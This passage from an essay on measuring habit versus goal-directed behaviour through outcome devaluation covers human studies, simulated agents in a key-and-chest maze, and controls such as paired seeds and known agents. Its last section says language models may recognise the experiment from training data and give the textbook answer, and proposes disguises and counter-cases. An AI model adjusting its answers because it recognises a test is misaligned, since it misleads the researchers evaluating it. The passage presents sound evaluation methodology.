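
| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor against an effect of training |
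|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.7 |
| Pressing keys for coins under time pressure | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.0 |
| Pressing buttons for snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | 4.0 |
| Pressing buttons for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | 3.7 |

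The last three experiments give moderate evidence that longer training made no difference. The first experiment gives little evidence either way, and the second gives slight evidence of an effect (p = 0.062). But in the second, the people with the most training were no less sensitive than those with the least, so the pattern doesn't fit a habit that grows with practice.

De Wit and colleagues based their sample sizes on the one earlier success, whose reported effect size was 0.78. They recruited enough people for about an 80% chance of finding an effect roughly half as large. They also checked that the devaluation had worked. In the shock experiment, for example, responses fell by 74% when the electrodes for that shock were disconnected and by 2% when they weren't.

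These checks show that the tasks could detect goal-directed behaviour, but not that the tasks could detect a habit growing with practice, because no known procedure reliably produces such a habit in people. De Wit and colleagues accept that still longer training might have produced one.

Some evidence also suggests that persistence after devaluation reflects weak planning more than strong habits. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that compared people's devaluation results with their choices on the two-step task, including *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015). People who showed more model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, but the amount of model-free learning made no difference.

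In the key-and-chest experiment, a D within the margin is informative only if the agent also passes the consumption test and can retrain. Even then, two explanations in the prediction table fit the result. The agent may be using cached values, or it may be a planner that inferred a new context.

### Copies, known agents and internal predictions

If the experimenter copies each agent, the devalued and non-devalued groups start out identical. The copies can also face the same test mazes with the same random numbers. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that sharing random numbers can make results under different conditions rise and fall together, so that the difference between them varies less. This helps most when agents differ in their general preference for the key. It doesn't remove differences in how sensitive they are to devaluation, which caused most of the spread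 in the invented example.

An experimenter can also build agents whose workings are known and run them through the whole protocol. This provides the positive control that de Wit and colleagues lacked, since an agent built on cached values should keep responding after devaluation and a planner should not. Musial and colleagues similarly ran each of several algorithms 1,000 times through every condition their human participants had faced. Simulations can also include damaged agents. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* tested simulated rats in one-lever and two-lever devaluation experiments, both intact and with parts of the model disabled to match brain lesions in real rats.

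For the maze, the experimenter could build one agent for each row of the prediction table. The planner that forgets, for instance, would be an ordinary planner whose records of the start of the maze have been deleted. A colleague could then analyse the results without knowing which agent produced them. If the colleague mistakes an agent that uses cached values for a planner, the experimenter should fix the protocol before testing an unfamiliar agent. The known agents should be about as noisy as the unfamiliar one, because less noisy agents would make the test seem more sensitive than it is.

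Experimenters can sometimes also read an artificial agent's predictions, but these need careful interpretation. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) changed only the inventory in an agent's input and recorded how much future reward its network predicted. Adding an item lowered the prediction, because the network had learned that the game offered a limited amount of reward and used the inventory to estimate how much was left.

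A lower prediction when the agent holds the key might mean that the agent has less left to gain, even if the key is just as useful. A better measure compares the key's effect on the prediction in the copy with the devalued chest to its effect in the unchanged copy.

### Language models that know the experiment

Unlike a rat, a language model has probably been trained on many descriptions of devaluation experiments, in which an animal learns to press a lever for pellets, the pellets are paired with illness, and a goal-directed animal then stops pressing. The model may therefore recognise not only that it is being tested but also which experiment is being used, and give the textbook response.

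The problem is milder with human participants. Watson and colleagues note that people know they are in a psychological experiment and usually learn from the instructions when a new phase begins. This may be enough to make them reconsider their goals. Experimenters can choose people who haven't studied the topic, but they can't easily remove it from a model's training data.

The experimenter can disguise the experiment, for example as a filing job in which one form leads to a permit and another to a refund, and check the disguise by asking a separate copy of the model what the instructions resemble. If the model avoids the useless option in the familiar version but not in the disguised one, and the two versions are equally difficult, it probably recognized the familiar experiment.

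Another precaution is to include a case where the textbook response to devaluation is wrong. The experimenter tells the model that chests are now worth 0 points but keys can be sold for 1 point. An agent that works out the results of its actions should keep fetching the key, while one that has only learned to abandon the tool for a devalued prize should leave it. A version in which keys sell for 0 points would show whether the model is responding to the price or just to the extra sentence.
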